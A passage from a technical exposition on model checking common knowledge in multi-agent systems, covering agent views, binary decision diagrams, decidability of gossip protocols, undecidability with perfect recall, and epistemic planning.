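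A limit of one lost message rules out the run that destroyed common knowledge in the reactor, but a limit of one faulty agent in the sending-omissions model does not, because a faulty agent 1 could omit both messages to agent 2. But the protocols that Alpturer and colleagues study only have to coordinate the non-faulty agents, while the reactor needs all three.

### Three views an agent can have

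The modeller must also decide how much the agents remember. Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, distinguish three kinds of view. An agent may have only its current observation, its current observation and the time (the clock semantics), or the full sequence of its observations since the start (a version of perfect recall in which agents notice every tick of the clock).

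Whether the agents have a clock can change the result even when the network is reliable. In the reactor example with certain delivery, suppose the agents have only their current observations. Agent 1 sees whether there is a hazard, and the other two see whether a "halt" has arrived. Agent 1 observes "hazard" both before and after the round, so it can't tell whether the message has arrived yet. Before the round, agent 2 has received nothing and can't rule out that there is no hazard. The search follows these two steps and returns "no". With a clock, agent 1 can tell the two times apart, and the search returns "yes" again. Huang and van der Meyden (2010), in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking*, study the clock semantics for a similar reason. Many real systems use clocks, for example for timeouts, and current observations alone omit the information agents get from clock readings.

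Common knowledge also depends on what the agents remember. Suppose each agent observes only the messages that arrived in the latest round, and agent 1 sends "halt" once, in round 1. If agents 2 and 3 have a clock but no memory, they lose the information in round 2, because nothing arrives in that round whether or not there was a hazard. If they have perfect recall, they keep the information and the hazard remains common knowledge.

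Richer views split cells and never merge them. So, provided that the set of runs stays the same, a plain fact that is common knowledge when agents have only their current observations is also common knowledge when they have a clock or perfect recall. Likewise, if the fact is not common knowledge under richer views, it is not common knowledge under poorer ones. This is why Halpern and Moses favour complete histories for impossibility proofs, since agents that can't coordinate when they remember everything also can't coordinate when they remember less. To show that the real agents do have common knowledge, an engineer should use views no richer than theirs.

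### Why two of the views keep the model finite

A system with finitely many states can run forever, so it has infinitely many points, but the search needs a finite list. Such a list is easy to get when views contain only the current observation, because two points in the same state then give every agent the same view and have the same possible futures. The program can treat them as one point, so it needs at most one point per state.

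With a clock, an agent's knowledge depends on both the current state and which states are possible at the current time. In *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden therefore pair each state with the set of states the system could be in at that moment. Two points with the same pair are interchangeable. A system with |S| states has at most 2^|S| such sets, so the number of pairs is finite, though it may be very large. Moving along an agent's line changes the state but never the set, because every agent knows the time. A path to any reachable point therefore still needs fewer than |S| steps.

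The sets can take a long time to repeat. For example, a machine could have six loops of 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 states, pick one when it starts, and go round it forever. It has only 41 states in all, but the set of states it could be in takes 30,030 steps to repeat, because all six loops must be back at their starting points at the same time.

Checking a fact at one fixed time avoids most of this. To check the reactor after round 2, the program starts with the set of initial states, replaces it twice with the set of all possible next states, and searches within the result. Huang and van der Meyden's *Symbolic Model Checking Algorithms for Temporal-Epistemic Logic* describes this as one of the methods in MCK, a model checker for the logic of knowledge.

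Under perfect recall, views get longer with every step, so no finite set of views covers every time. A check up to a fixed round is still finite because there are only finitely many histories of that length, which is why the reactor example could use perfect recall. Without a fixed limit, adding knowledge operators to linear-time logic raises the complexity of model checking from PSPACE to non-elementary, according to *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes. Non-elementary means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Adding common knowledge can make the problem undecidable.

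Engelhardt and colleagues prove that the check stays in PSPACE, even with perfect recall and common knowledge, if the agents can communicate only through broadcasts that reach everyone at the same moment. Their examples include the card game bridge, where each player holds private cards but everyone sees every bid and every card played.

### The cost when the model is a program

The N × n estimate assumes that someone has already listed the points. If engineers instead write a program for each agent, a state of the whole system consists of one local state for each agent. The number of these combined states can grow exponentially with the number of agents, a problem called state explosion, which can make listing them all impractical.

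Lomuscio and Raimondi prove that model checking is PSPACE-complete for such programs when the formulas combine knowledge with branching time, the logic of what happens in some or all possible futures. Their agents know only what follows from their current local states. To test whether agent i knows a fact, the algorithm behind the upper bound guesses a state in which agent i has the same local state as now, checks that the system can reach it, and checks whether the fact is false there. The algorithm stores only a few states at a time instead of listing them all, and each state takes little space to write down even if there are billions of them.

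Their theorem covers knowledge (K) but not common knowledge (C), though the same approach works for C. The algorithm can guess a path one step at a time, storing only the current state and a step counter, until it reaches a state where the fact fails. Because this takes little memory, the problem stays in PSPACE when common knowledge is included. The algorithm may still take a long time, because the path may be exponentially long.

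With a clock, the check can be hard even if the input lists every state. Engelhardt and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete for formulas that combine linear time, knowledge and common knowledge. Checking linear-time formulas is PSPACE-complete even without knowledge operators, but the time then grows exponentially only with the formula, which is usually short, and linearly with the model, which may be huge. With knowledge operators and a clock, some fixed formulas cannot be checked in time polynomial in the size of the model unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

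The requirement for the reactor is easier to check. Whenever any agent is halting, it must be common knowledge that all three are. Huang and van der Meyden examine a restricted language that can express such safety requirements. For a listed model and clock views, a program can check them in polynomial time if it can use a solver for problems in NP. This can still be hard in the worst case, but the bound is well below the one for the full language.

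### Binary decision diagrams

Symbolic model checkers store sets of states in compressed form instead of listing each state. They usually use a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart. Each box tests one yes-or-no variable and has two exits, and every path ends in either "in the set" or "not in the set". To build one, we can start with the full tree that tests all the variables in a fixed order, merge identical parts, and delete any test whose two exits lead to the same place. Huang and van der Meyden give an example with three variables a, b and c, where the set contains the assignments that make exactly one of a and b true. The full tree has seven tests, while the diagram has three: one for a, two for b and none for c.

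A diagram can be far smaller than a list of the points it represents. Suppose that agent 1 sends "halt" to each of 30 other agents if there is a hazard, and the network may lose any of the messages. There are 2^30 possible outcomes if there is a hazard and one if there isn't, so there are more than a billion points after the round. The diagram for the set of these points needs only 31 tests. It first tests whether there is a hazard. If there is, the point is in the set whichever messages arrived. If there isn't, the diagram tests the 30 agents one by one to confirm that none has received anything.

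Huang and van der Meyden describe an algorithm that checks whether a fact is common knowledge by solving a fixed-point equation step by step. It starts with the set of all possible states. Each pass removes every state that some agent cannot tell apart from a state where the fact is false, or from a state that an earlier pass removed. When a pass removes nothing, the fact is common knowledge in the remaining states.

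With 30 recipients, the first pass leaves only the state where every copy arrived, because in every other state somebody doesn't know about the hazard. The second pass removes that state too, because agent 1 can't distinguish it from states that the first pass removed. This shows that the hazard isn't common knowledge in any of the more than a billion states, and the program doesn't have to visit them individually.

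Each pass takes a few operations on diagrams. The program stores an agent's lines as a diagram representing a set of pairs of states, with a second copy of every variable for the second state in each pair. It combines this diagram with the one for the bad states to get the pairs that lead to a bad state. It then drops the second state of each pair, which leaves the states to remove.

The program must also exclude states that the system can never enter. In the reactor with guaranteed delivery, one impossible combination of values is "no hazard, but agents 2 and 3 have received 'halt'". If the program counted this as a point, agent 2 could never rule it out, and the check would wrongly find that agent 2 doesn't know about the hazard. Huang and van der Meyden therefore restrict the search to states that occur in some run.

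The size of a diagram can depend heavily on the order of the tests. Suppose an agent observes 20 yes-or-no variables, so it cannot distinguish two states if all 20 match. A diagram that tests each variable of the first state next to its copy in the second needs 60 tests. If it tests all the variables of the first state before any of the second, it needs a separate branch for every combination of their values, which takes more than three million tests. Finding the best order is NP-hard, though Huang and van der Meyden note that good rules of thumb exist. Some sets have no compact diagram in any order, and Lomuscio and Raimondi point out that their symbolic checker, MCMAS, can take exponential time. So far, Alpturer and colleagues have been able to check consensus protocols with MCK only for small numbers of agents.

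MCK and MCMAS offer different views. In MCK, the engineer declares which variables each agent can observe and then selects current observations, a clock or perfect recall. MCMAS bases knowledge on the agent's current local state alone, so an engineer who wants the agents to have a clock must add a round counter to each local state, with an upper limit to keep the model finite. Memory also needs extra variables, and the engineer should add only memory that the real agents have, since any more can create common knowledge that they lack.

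## Gossip protocols, where the check is decidable although histories are unbounded

The checks described so far need a finite list of points or a fixed last round, and gossip protocols have neither. In these protocols, agents spread information through private two-party calls. Engineers use such protocols to replicate data and to pass information through communication networks. Agents can make any number of calls and remember all their own, so there are infinitely many possible histories and no limit on the length of a view. Apt and Wojtczak proved that a program can nevertheless decide whether non-nested formulas about common knowledge are true.

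### Secrets, calls and views

There are n agents, with n at least 3, and each starts with one secret that nobody else holds. Agent a's secret is A, agent b's is B, and so on. In a call, two agents tell each other every secret they hold, so afterwards both hold the same set. An agent who holds every secret is an expert. With three agents, the calls ac, bc and ac have these effects:

| After | a holds | b holds | c holds |
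|---|---|---|---|
| no calls | A | B | C |
| ac | A, C | B | A, C |
| ac, bc | A, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| ac, bc, ac | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

A point in this model is a finite history of calls. Agents have no clock and don't notice calls between other agents. An agent's view is the list of its own calls, in order, with the set of secrets that it and its partner held after each one. In the example, a's view contains two calls with c. They both held A and C after the first call, and all three secrets after the second. Agent a can infer that b and c called each other in between, because c gained B, but a can't tell whether they called once or five times.

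Callers see only the combined set of secrets, so agent a doesn't observe which ones c brought to the call. Other gossip logics give agents more information. For example, *You can only be lucky once* (van Ditmarsch and Gattinger, 2024) lets callers see what each of them contributed.

The basic statements of Apt and Wojtczak's logic have the form "agent a holds secret B". Larger formulas combine these with "not", "and" and the operator C for any group of agents. The secrets have no content in the model, so a formula can express that the heating agent's sensor reading has reached the cooling agent, but not that the reading calls for a shutdown.

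The search from the previous section would never finish for gossip protocols, because an agent's cell can contain infinitely many histories. After a single call between a and b, for example, a can't rule out that b and c have since called each other any number of times. The solution depends on whether the group has one member, two, or more.

### One agent

In a group of one, common knowledge is the same as knowledge. Apt and Wojtczak had already covered this case in *On decidability of a logic of gossips* (2016). The main idea is to leave out redundant calls, in which neither agent learns a new secret.

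To decide whether agent a knows that agent c holds secret B, a program must examine every history that gives a its present view. If one of these histories contains a redundant call between two other agents, the program can delete the call. Everyone still holds the same secrets at every later stage, so neither a's view nor the answer to whether c holds B changes.

These deletions leave only finitely many histories. The number of secrets held, summed over all n agents, starts at n and can't exceed n², the total when every agent holds every secret. Every call that isn't redundant raises this sum by at least one, so no history contains more than n² − n such calls. If agent a has made m calls, the program only needs to examine histories of up to m + n² − n calls. With three agents, that is six more than a has made.

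### Two agents

In a group of two, a path through the reachable set can switch between a's lines and b's. Any call other than ab leaves out at least one of the two. If such a call is redundant, the agent it leaves out can't tell whether it took place, so deleting it gives another history in the reachable set, with everyone holding the same secrets as before. Calls between a and b can't be deleted, because both agents remember them, so every history in the reachable set contains the same number of these calls, say k.

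After the deletions, a history consists of k calls between a and b and at most n² − n others, so it has at most k + n² − n calls. For three agents and one ab call, the limit is seven calls. Three calls are possible at each stage, so there are only 3,280 histories of up to seven calls.

The program also has to determine which of these short histories are reachable. A path between two of them may pass through longer histories, but these don't have to be much longer. Suppose a has the same view in two histories, so that each call by a in one has a counterpart in the other. If the program deletes every call from both histories except the ab calls, the calls that aren't redundant, and the calls by a whose counterparts aren't redundant, a's two views still match, and each history has at most k + 2(n² − n) calls left. The program therefore only needs to search histories up to that length. For three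 agents and one ab call, the limit is 13 calls, which allows about 2.4 million histories.

### Three or more agents

With three or more members, a group can have common knowledge only of facts that are true after every possible history. The proof is short:

1. Take any history and look at its last call. Only two agents take part in it, so it leaves out at least one member of the group.
2. That member has the same view with or without the call, so one step leads to the history without it.
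3. Repeating this removes every call and leads to the empty history.
4. Steps also work in reverse, so the empty history leads to every other history. The reachable set therefore always contains all histories.

So it is common knowledge in such a group that each agent holds its own secret, but it never becomes common knowledge that one agent holds another's. Suppose the three reactor agents communicate by private calls, and each may halt only when it is common knowledge among them that all three hold the heating agent's reading. They will never halt, however many calls they make. In general, if three or more agents may act only when a fact is common knowledge among them, they can never act unless the fact was always true, in which case they can act from the start, before any calls.

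More informative calls can add levels of shared knowledge but can't produce common knowledge, because the proof doesn't depend on what the agents tell each other. Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger report that if agents may also pass on what they know about each other's knowledge, each further level takes n − 2 more calls. If they exchange only secrets, ten agents need 16 calls before all of them are experts, and 53 before everyone knows that everyone is an expert. Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger prove that four or more such agents never reach the next level, where everyone knows that everyone knows that everyone is an expert.

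A clock can change the result. In *Self-Correcting Gossip Protocols*, Cignarale, van Ditmarsch and colleagues (2026) study agents who notice every round, with exactly one call in each. If there are only three agents and nothing can go wrong in a call, the agent left out knows that the other two are talking. All three can then work out the whole history, and after the calls ac, bc and ac it is common knowledge that they are all experts. This no longer works with a fourth agent, because an agent who is left out can't tell which two of the other three are talking.

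### Why a call gives two agents common knowledge

Two agents can gain common knowledge because they can take part in the same call. Suppose a and b share a call after which both hold C. Both their views record the call and the set of secrets it ended with. So in every history reachable by following a's and b's lines, the corresponding call ended with the same set and both agents hold C, which makes it common knowledge between them that both hold C.

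A call is thus a perfectly coordinated event, but only because the model assumes that it either succeeds for both agents or doesn't happen. Two programs that exchange messages over a lossy network have no such guarantee. The model also assumes that secrets arrive intact. Cignarale and colleagues drop this assumption by giving each secret the value 0 or 1 and allowing at most one transmission error in a history. After a's first call with b, a holds a value for b's secret but doesn't know that it is correct.

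Apt and Wojtczak give an example protocol that uses common knowledge between pairs of agents. The agents form a connected network, and each can call only its neighbours. Agent i calls its neighbour j if i holds some secret and it is not common knowledge between them that j holds it too. Agent i can check this condition from its own view, because the members of a group always know whether a fact is common knowledge among them.

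Each call makes at least one more such fact common knowledge, and the fact remains common knowledge because agents never lose secrets. The agents must therefore eventually stop calling. By then, each agent holds every secret its neighbours hold, and since the network is connected, everyone is an expert. Each pair of neighbours has common knowledge that both are experts. But no group of three has common knowledge that all three are experts, even if every pair in the group has common knowledge that both are.

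### Four levels for agents who have not called each other

If a and b have never called each other, a finite depth of knowledge can replace common knowledge between them. Write K_abab(fact) for "a knows that b knows that a knows that b knows the fact". Apt and Wojtczak prove that, after any history without an ab call, K_abab(fact) and C_ab(fact) are equivalent if the fact contains no negation. They show that four steps always lead back to the empty history:

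1. Agent a can't rule out that b made all its calls shortly before the call in which a first gained B. If a doesn't hold B, it can't rule out that b has made no calls.
2. In that history, b can't rule out that nothing has happened since b's own last call.
3. If the history stopped there, nothing from b has reached a yet, so a can't rule out that b has made no calls.
4. If b has made no calls, it can't rule out that nobody has.

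So if K_abab(fact) holds, the fact is true after the empty history. A formula without negation that is true at the start stays true, because agents never lose secrets. The fact is therefore true after every history, which makes it common knowledge.

Three levels are not enough. In the history ac, bc, ac from the table, agent a knows that b knows that a knows that c holds A. Agent a can tell that b and c have called each other, that b must have gained A in that call, and that b could therefore infer that a had called c. But the fourth level fails because, as far as b can tell, the history may have stopped after ac and bc. If it had, a could think that only ac had taken place. In that case b would have made no calls and could think that c didn't hold A.

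Facts with negation behave differently. Before any calls, a and b have common knowledge that if a holds B, then some third agent holds it too. Each would remember a call between them, so both know that B can only have reached a through somebody else. But this fact isn't true after every history, because it becomes false if the first call is between a and b.

For facts of this kind, seven levels are enough as long as a and b haven't called each other. Four steps lead from any history without an ab call to the empty history, and the same four in reverse lead from there to any other such history. The fourth and fifth steps both link histories that b can't tell apart, so they count as one, leaving seven in total.

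### Checking every history

To check a formula after every history, and not only after a given one, Apt and Wojtczak replace each of the infinitely many histories with a finite summary, which they call its epistemic pair-view. It records:

- which agent actually holds which secrets;
- for each agent, every distribution of secrets that the agent considers possible;
- for each pair of agents, every distribution that occurs somewhere in the pair's reachable set.

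Two histories with the same summary satisfy the same non-nested formulas. The first entry determines plain facts such as "a holds B", the second what each agent knows, and the third what is common knowledge in each pair. Larger groups have the same common knowledge after every history, so the summary can omit it. Evaluating nested formulas may require more information, because agents can hold the same secrets after two histories but know different things about each other.

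The number of summaries is finite. Three agents and three secrets give nine yes-or-no facts about who holds what, so there are at most 2^9 = 512 distributions and 2^512 sets of distributions. Apt and Wojtczak count one such set for each of the nine ordered pairs of agents, where a paired with a stands for a alone, and one more for the actual distribution, which makes (2^512)^10 = 2^5120 possible summaries. If a history has more calls than that, some summary must occur twice, and Apt and Wojtczak cut out the calls in between. A program then only has to check histories of up to 2^5120 calls. This number has 1,542 digits, so the argument proves that an algorithm exists but does not give one that anybody could run.

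The argument also has a gap. Cutting out calls is safe only if the summary after one more call is determined by the previous summary and that call, and the rule Apt and Wojtczak give for computing the new summary is wrong. If the only call so far is between a and b, then under the rule c holds only C throughout the pair's reachable set. But a can't rule out that b has since called c, in which case c would hold all three secrets.

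Their conclusion is still correct, and another argument leads to it with a far lower limit. Suppose two agents repeat a call, and nobody has gained a secret since the first of the two calls, including in the repeat. Apt, Kopczyński and Wojtczak, in *On the Computational Complexity of Gossip Protocols*, show that deleting the repeat doesn't change the truth of any non-nested formula about individual knowledge. The same is true of common knowledge. Say the repeated call is ab:

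- A pair other than a and b has at least one member who takes no part in the call. That member can't notice the deletion, so the pair's reachable set stays the same.
- For a and b, first delete all the calls between the first ab call and the repeat. These calls are redundant and each leaves out a or b, so this doesn't change the pair's reachable set either. The two ab calls are now next to each other, and Apt and Wojtczak prove that repeating a call immediately never changes the truth of any formula.

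With three agents, these deletions shorten every history to at most 18 calls. At most six calls give anyone a new secret, and the first call of a history is always one of them. At most two redundant calls that aren't repeats can follow each of these before the next, because only three different calls are possible. The shortened history therefore has at most six stretches of at most three calls each. For n agents, Apt and Wojtczak show that every history of n^4 calls or more contains a repeat that can be deleted.

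The same limit makes it possible to check whole protocols. A gossip protocol gives each agent rules of the form "if this condition holds, make this call", where the conditions are non-nested formulas. The protocol is partially correct if everyone is an expert whenever it stops, and it terminates if it always stops. Deleting a repeat doesn't affect any later condition, so the protocol still allows the shortened history. A program can therefore check partial correctness by examining only histories of fewer than n^4 calls.

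To check whether a protocol always terminates, the program searches for a history of n^4 calls that the protocol allows. If one exists, it contains a repeated call that changes nothing, so the condition for making that call was true before it and is still true afterwards. The agents can therefore make the same call forever. If no allowed history is that long, the protocol always terminates.

### What the check costs without common knowledge

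An agent may need a lot of computation to evaluate its own conditions, even when they concern only individual knowledge. To find out whether it knows a fact, it has to work out which distributions of secrets could have arisen without its noticing. Apt, Kopczyński and Wojtczak prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any sequence of calls leads to a given distribution. They turn a graph into a distribution that the agents can reach only if the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. Graph colouring is a standard problem with no known fast algorithm.

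The cost depends on the formulas and on the question:

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is a formula without K true after a given history? | polynomial time |
| Is a formula without K true after every history? | coNP-complete |
| Does one agent know a formula without K, after a given history? | coNP-complete |
| Is a non-nested formula with K true after a given history? | complete for polynomial time with an NP solver that receives all its questions at once |
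| Is a protocol with such conditions partially correct, and does it terminate? | in coNP^NP |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. In coNP^NP, the program that checks the proof may also use a solver for NP problems. Apt and colleagues' coNP^NP bound for checking a protocol greatly improves on the earlier bound, a running time that was a tower of three exponentials.

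Protocols with simpler calling conditions are easier to check. In *Propositional Gossip Protocols*, Livesey and Wojtczak study protocols in which an agent decides whether to call by looking only at which secrets it holds, such as "call anyone whose secret you don't have". Checking that such a protocol is correct, which means both partial correctness and termination, is coNP-complete, and they have implemented the check with the model checker nuXmv. But they also prove that a correct protocol of this kind exists only if every two agents are directly linked.

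Apt and colleagues leave the complexity of the problem with common knowledge to future work. But the path-guessing method from the previous section shows that the problem is in PSPACE for non-nested formulas, because the limits derived above ensure that every history on the path has polynomial length.

### Nested formulas

In 2017 Apt and Wojtczak left open whether their decidability results extend to nested formulas, and whether common knowledge is always equivalent to some finite depth of knowledge. Their 2019 list of open problems still includes the second question, which they couldn't answer even for common knowledge of a plain fact. They also ask for the complexity of the full language with the common knowledge operator C, and for a set of axioms.

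*The Logic of Gossiping* (Van Ditmarsch, Van Der Hoek and Kuijer, 2020) proves that, for individual knowledge, model checking and validity are decidable in a large number of gossip models. These models differ in how private the calls are, which direction secrets flow and whether agents learn exactly what their partners hold. Van Ditmarsch and Gattinger explain that in the model without a clock, the truth value of every formula about individual knowledge, however deeply nested, stops changing after a number of calls that is polynomial in the number of agents. A program can therefore check formulas such as "the heating agent knows that the cooling agent knows that the feed agent holds the reading".

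This language has no operator for common knowledge. For groups of three or more, that matters little, because C(fact) is either true after every history or false after every history. Once a program has worked out which, it can replace C(fact) with "true" or "false" in any larger formula. Common knowledge in a pair is the difficult case, for instance when the reactor's supervisor has to know that the heating and cooling agents have common knowledge that both hold the reading. No published result seems to cover formulas of this kind in general.

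## Where the check becomes undecidable, or its decidability is unknown

A program can check what is common knowledge among gossip agents, even though they remember all their calls and have no clock. No program can do this for finite-state systems in general. In 1999, van der Meyden and Shilov proved that model checking is undecidable for agents with perfect recall, even with only two agents, if formulas can combine common knowledge with the temporal operator "until". "p until q" means that q holds at some point and p holds at every moment before then. In *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (2002), Shilov and Garanina report this result and prove the same for branching time.

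"Until" matters because it has no time limit. "Eventually q" is short for "true until q", and "always q" means that q never fails. Safety requirements usually start with "always", so they are in the language the theorem covers.

### How a chain of histories can carry out a computation

The proof relies on chains of histories in which each history is indistinguishable from the next to at least one agent. These chains can grow with the length of the histories. In a version of the R2 and D2 example from van der Meyden's *Dynamics of Common Knowledge*, a chain of 2(n − 1) steps connects a history of n states in which the message arrived immediately to one in which the sender has sent nothing.

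With other rules for the system, every two steps can carry out one step of a Turing machine's computation instead of shifting the sending time. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will accept its input. Shilov and Garanina turn the question of whether a machine accepts its input into a question about common knowledge.

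Their system produces one symbol per time step, so we can read a history of m symbols as a tape with m cells. One of the symbols also records where the head is and which state the machine is in. The system can produce the tape as it looks at any stage of the computation, but it doesn't run the machine, and the stages are alternative histories of the same length. It can also produce strings that describe a single step of the machine.

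Shilov and Garanina's example is a machine that doubles a row of 1s. L and R mark the ends of its working area, and B is a blank cell. One of its rules is "if you read R in state q1, write 1, move right and switch to state q2". Applying this rule involves three histories:

| History | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | L | 0 | 0 | R, state q1 | B | B |
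| Description of the step | L | 0 | 0 | R, old state q1 | B, new state q2 | B |
| After the step | L | 0 | 0 | 1 | B, state q2 | B |

Agent 1 can't see the new state, so it has the same view in the first two histories. Agent 2 sees the new state and the newly written 1, but neither the old state nor the symbol that the 1 replaced, so it has the same view in the last two. One step along agent 1's line and one along agent 2's therefore lead from one stage of the computation to the next. The head only moves to a neighbouring cell, so a system with finitely many states can ensure that each description follows the machine's rules.

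The set reachable from the history that contains the machine's input includes every later stage of the computation that fits on m cells. The lines work in both directions, so the set also includes stages from which the machine could have arrived at this one. These extra stages don't affect the result, because the machine is deterministic and stops when it accepts. If any mixture of forward and backward steps connects the input to an accepting stage, the machine can also reach that stage by forward steps alone. So it is common knowledge that the machine has not accepted, unless the machine can accept its input using at most m cells.

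A program can check this for a fixed m. But the machine may need more cells, and each further time step adds a blank cell to the end of the tape. The formula "eventually, it is not common knowledge that the machine has not accepted" is therefore true exactly when the machine accepts, however much tape it needs. A program that could check this formula in every model could also decide whether any given Turing machine accepts, which is impossible.

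### Forbidding nested operators does not help

The formula in this proof is non-nested, with a single common-knowledge operator applied to a plain fact. Shilov and Garanina print C where their argument needs its dual, "the fact holds somewhere in the reachable set", but the dual is just "not C(not ...)" and adds no nesting. The formula is also the same for every machine, and only the model changes. Restricting formulas to non-nested ones, as Apt and Wojtczak do for gossip, therefore doesn't make the check decidable for perfect recall in general.

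It is still undecidable whether the formula holds after every history, which is the question Apt and Wojtczak answer for gossip. Adding one marked run to the model shows this. The run produces the machine's input followed by blanks forever, and the agents can't see the mark. The requirement "always, if the run is marked, it is common knowledge that the machine has not accepted" then holds throughout the system exactly when the machine never accepts. Many safety requirements have this form, in which some fact must be common knowledge whenever some condition holds.

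The check is easier for gossip because a program can delete most redundant calls without changing what is common knowledge. It can't make similar deletions in the Turing machine construction, because every symbol on the tape may matter.

### Without a clock, one history is enough

Perfect recall can be synchronous or asynchronous. Synchronous agents notice every tick of the clock, so they can always tell apart histories of different lengths. Asynchronous agents, which include gossip agents, notice only changes in what they observe.

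According to Shilov and Garanina, Van der Meyden proved in *Common Knowledge and Update in Finite Environments* (1998) that checking formulas without temporal operators is PSPACE-complete in the synchronous case and undecidable in the asynchronous one.

The Turing machine construction shows why the clock makes this difference. An agent without a clock can't tell how many identical blanks there are at the end of the tape, so one reachable set contains tapes of every length. Neighbouring cells in the working area need alternating marks, or the agents would also miss repeated symbols there. Because the reachable set already includes longer tapes, the formula doesn't need "eventually" to provide more cells. So even whether a plain fact is common knowledge after one given history can be undecidable.

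### What remains decidable, and at what cost

With a clock, perfect recall and common knowledge, the check is PSPACE-complete if formulas may contain "next" but not "until". A formula with three nested "next" operators looks three steps ahead, so the program only needs to examine histories up to a known length. An engineer can therefore check whether the hazard will be common knowledge after round 2, but cannot in general check whether it will ever become common knowledge.

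If formulas may contain "until" and K but not C, the check is decidable but can take an enormous amount of computation. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) determines the exact complexity, which had been an open problem for 20 years. It depends on the alternation depth, which measures how often nested K operators switch between agents. "K_heat(not K_heat(p))" has depth 1, and "K_heat(K_cool(p))" has depth 2. At depth 1 the check is PSPACE-complete, as it is for linear-time formulas without knowledge operators. At depth 2 it can need an exponential amount of memory, and each further alternation adds another exponential. The same bounds apply with and without a clock. Banning nesting therefore makes the check much easier when formulas contain K but not C.

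The exponentials come from tracking what each agent considers possible. For depth 1, Shilov and Garanina's method records the current state and, for each agent, the set of states that the agent considers possible. For depth 2, it records which of these depth-1 summaries each agent considers possible, and so on. A system with 10 states and two agents can have up to 10 × 2^20 summaries at depth 1, or about ten million. At depth 2, the limit has more than six million digits. Common knowledge involves every depth, so no finite depth is enough.

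This also limits how large k can be when an engineer checks E^k instead of C. In a group of two or more agents, E^k has alternation depth k, so each extra level may add another exponential to the complexity of the check.

Some deeply nested formulas take less time to check. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio study formulas about knowledge and the past. Checking positive formulas, roughly those that never deny that an agent knows something, takes time polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the operators are nested. Checking negative formulas takes exponential time.

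Limiting the agents' memory can also make the check decidable. If each agent remembers only its last 100 observations, for example, the modeller can store them in the system's state. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* describes this reduction, which works even with "until" and common knowledge, although the model grows exponentially with the number of agents. For a plain fact and the same set of runs, a "no" from this check might not hold for perfect recall, but a "yes" does, because remembering more never destroys common knowledge of such a fact.

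The same paper examines systems with "no learning", in which, roughly, an agent's present view determines everything it will observe later. If the agents also have synchronous perfect recall, the complexity of the check drops to PSPACE, even when formulas contain common knowledge. But the reactor agents do learn, because they can't predict whether a message about a hazard will arrive. Nobody knows whether the check is decidable for formulas with common knowledge when agents have no learning, perfect recall and no clock.

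### When one agent sees everything another sees

Restricting who can observe what may also help make the check decidable. Bozianu, Dima and Enea (2013), in *Model checking an Epistemic μ-calculus with Synchronous and Perfect Recall Semantics*, start from a language that allows fixed-point equations such as X = E(fact and X). The language can therefore express common knowledge together with "until", which makes checking it undecidable. They look for a large decidable part of the language, designed to exclude this kind of equation. In that part, two different agents' knowledge operators may both apply to an unsolved X only if one agent observes everything the other does.

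When two agents are related in this way, common knowledge between them is easy to check. Suppose the feed agent sees only a shared display, while the heating agent sees the display and its own sensor. If the heating agent can't distinguish two histories, the feed agent can't either. The heating agent's lines therefore add nothing to the reachable set, which is the feed agent's cell. So a fact is common knowledge between them exactly when the feed agent knows it. In a larger group whose members can be ranked in this way, common knowledge is whatever the least informed member knows.

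A program can then replace C with a single K, which lowers the complexity for an otherwise non-nested formula to PSPACE. Bozianu and colleagues note that the complexity of the full fragment is non-elementary. The simplification fails when two agents each have a private sensor, because neither sees everything the other sees.

### Probability

An engineer who can't get certainty might ask instead whether each agent considers a fact at least 99.9% likely. Van der Meyden and Patra (2015), in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, study such questions for systems that change state with known probabilities and that agents can only partly observe. When agents have synchronous perfect recall, the check was already known to be decidable for certain formulas that cover only a limited stretch of the future. Van der Meyden and Patra prove that it becomes undecidable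 once temporal operators can cover an infinite future.

Adding probability can make the check undecidable even for agents that have a clock but no memory, although checking ordinary common knowledge is decidable for such agents. This case is closely related to a logic of time and probability that is decidable except on a set of measure zero, which a random choice would almost never hit. Van der Meyden and Patra identify two extensions of that logic that make the check undecidable. One allows formulas to multiply probabilities, which is necessary to express that two failures are independent. The other allows quantifiers over sets of times to reach inside a statement about probability.

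### Planning and commutativity

Model checking starts from a given system. Planning is the problem of deciding whether some sequence of the agents' possible actions achieves a goal, such as common knowledge of the hazard. Dynamic epistemic logic represents an action as a set of events that may be taking place, together with which of them each agent can tell apart. To apply an action, a program pairs each possible state with each event that could occur in it. Repeated actions can therefore make the model larger and larger, and planning is undecidable in general.

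Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning*, add an axiom called commutativity:

K_i(K_j(fact)) implies K_j(K_i(fact)).

By their account, this makes planning decidable. It also gives common knowledge a finite form. In the picture of dots and lines, the axiom lets us swap neighbouring steps by different agents without changing where a path ends. We can therefore sort any path so that all of agent 1's steps come first, then agent 2's, and so on. Consecutive steps by the same agent merge into one, so every reachable point is at most one step per agent away. For the three reactor agents, C(fact) is then equivalent to K_1(K_2(K_3(fact))).

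However, the axiom fails in ordinary situations. In the reactor with a lossy network, suppose both copies of "halt" have arrived. Agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows about the hazard, because agent 1 reported it. But agent 1 doesn't know that agent 2 knows, because the network might have lost agent 2's copy.

It also fails for the three diners after the cook's announcement. Suppose only Cathy is messy. She sees two clean faces, so she knows that she is messy and that Jennifer can see it. But Jennifer doesn't know that Cathy knows, because if Jennifer were messy too, Cathy could be unsure about her own face.

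### Knowledge of strategies

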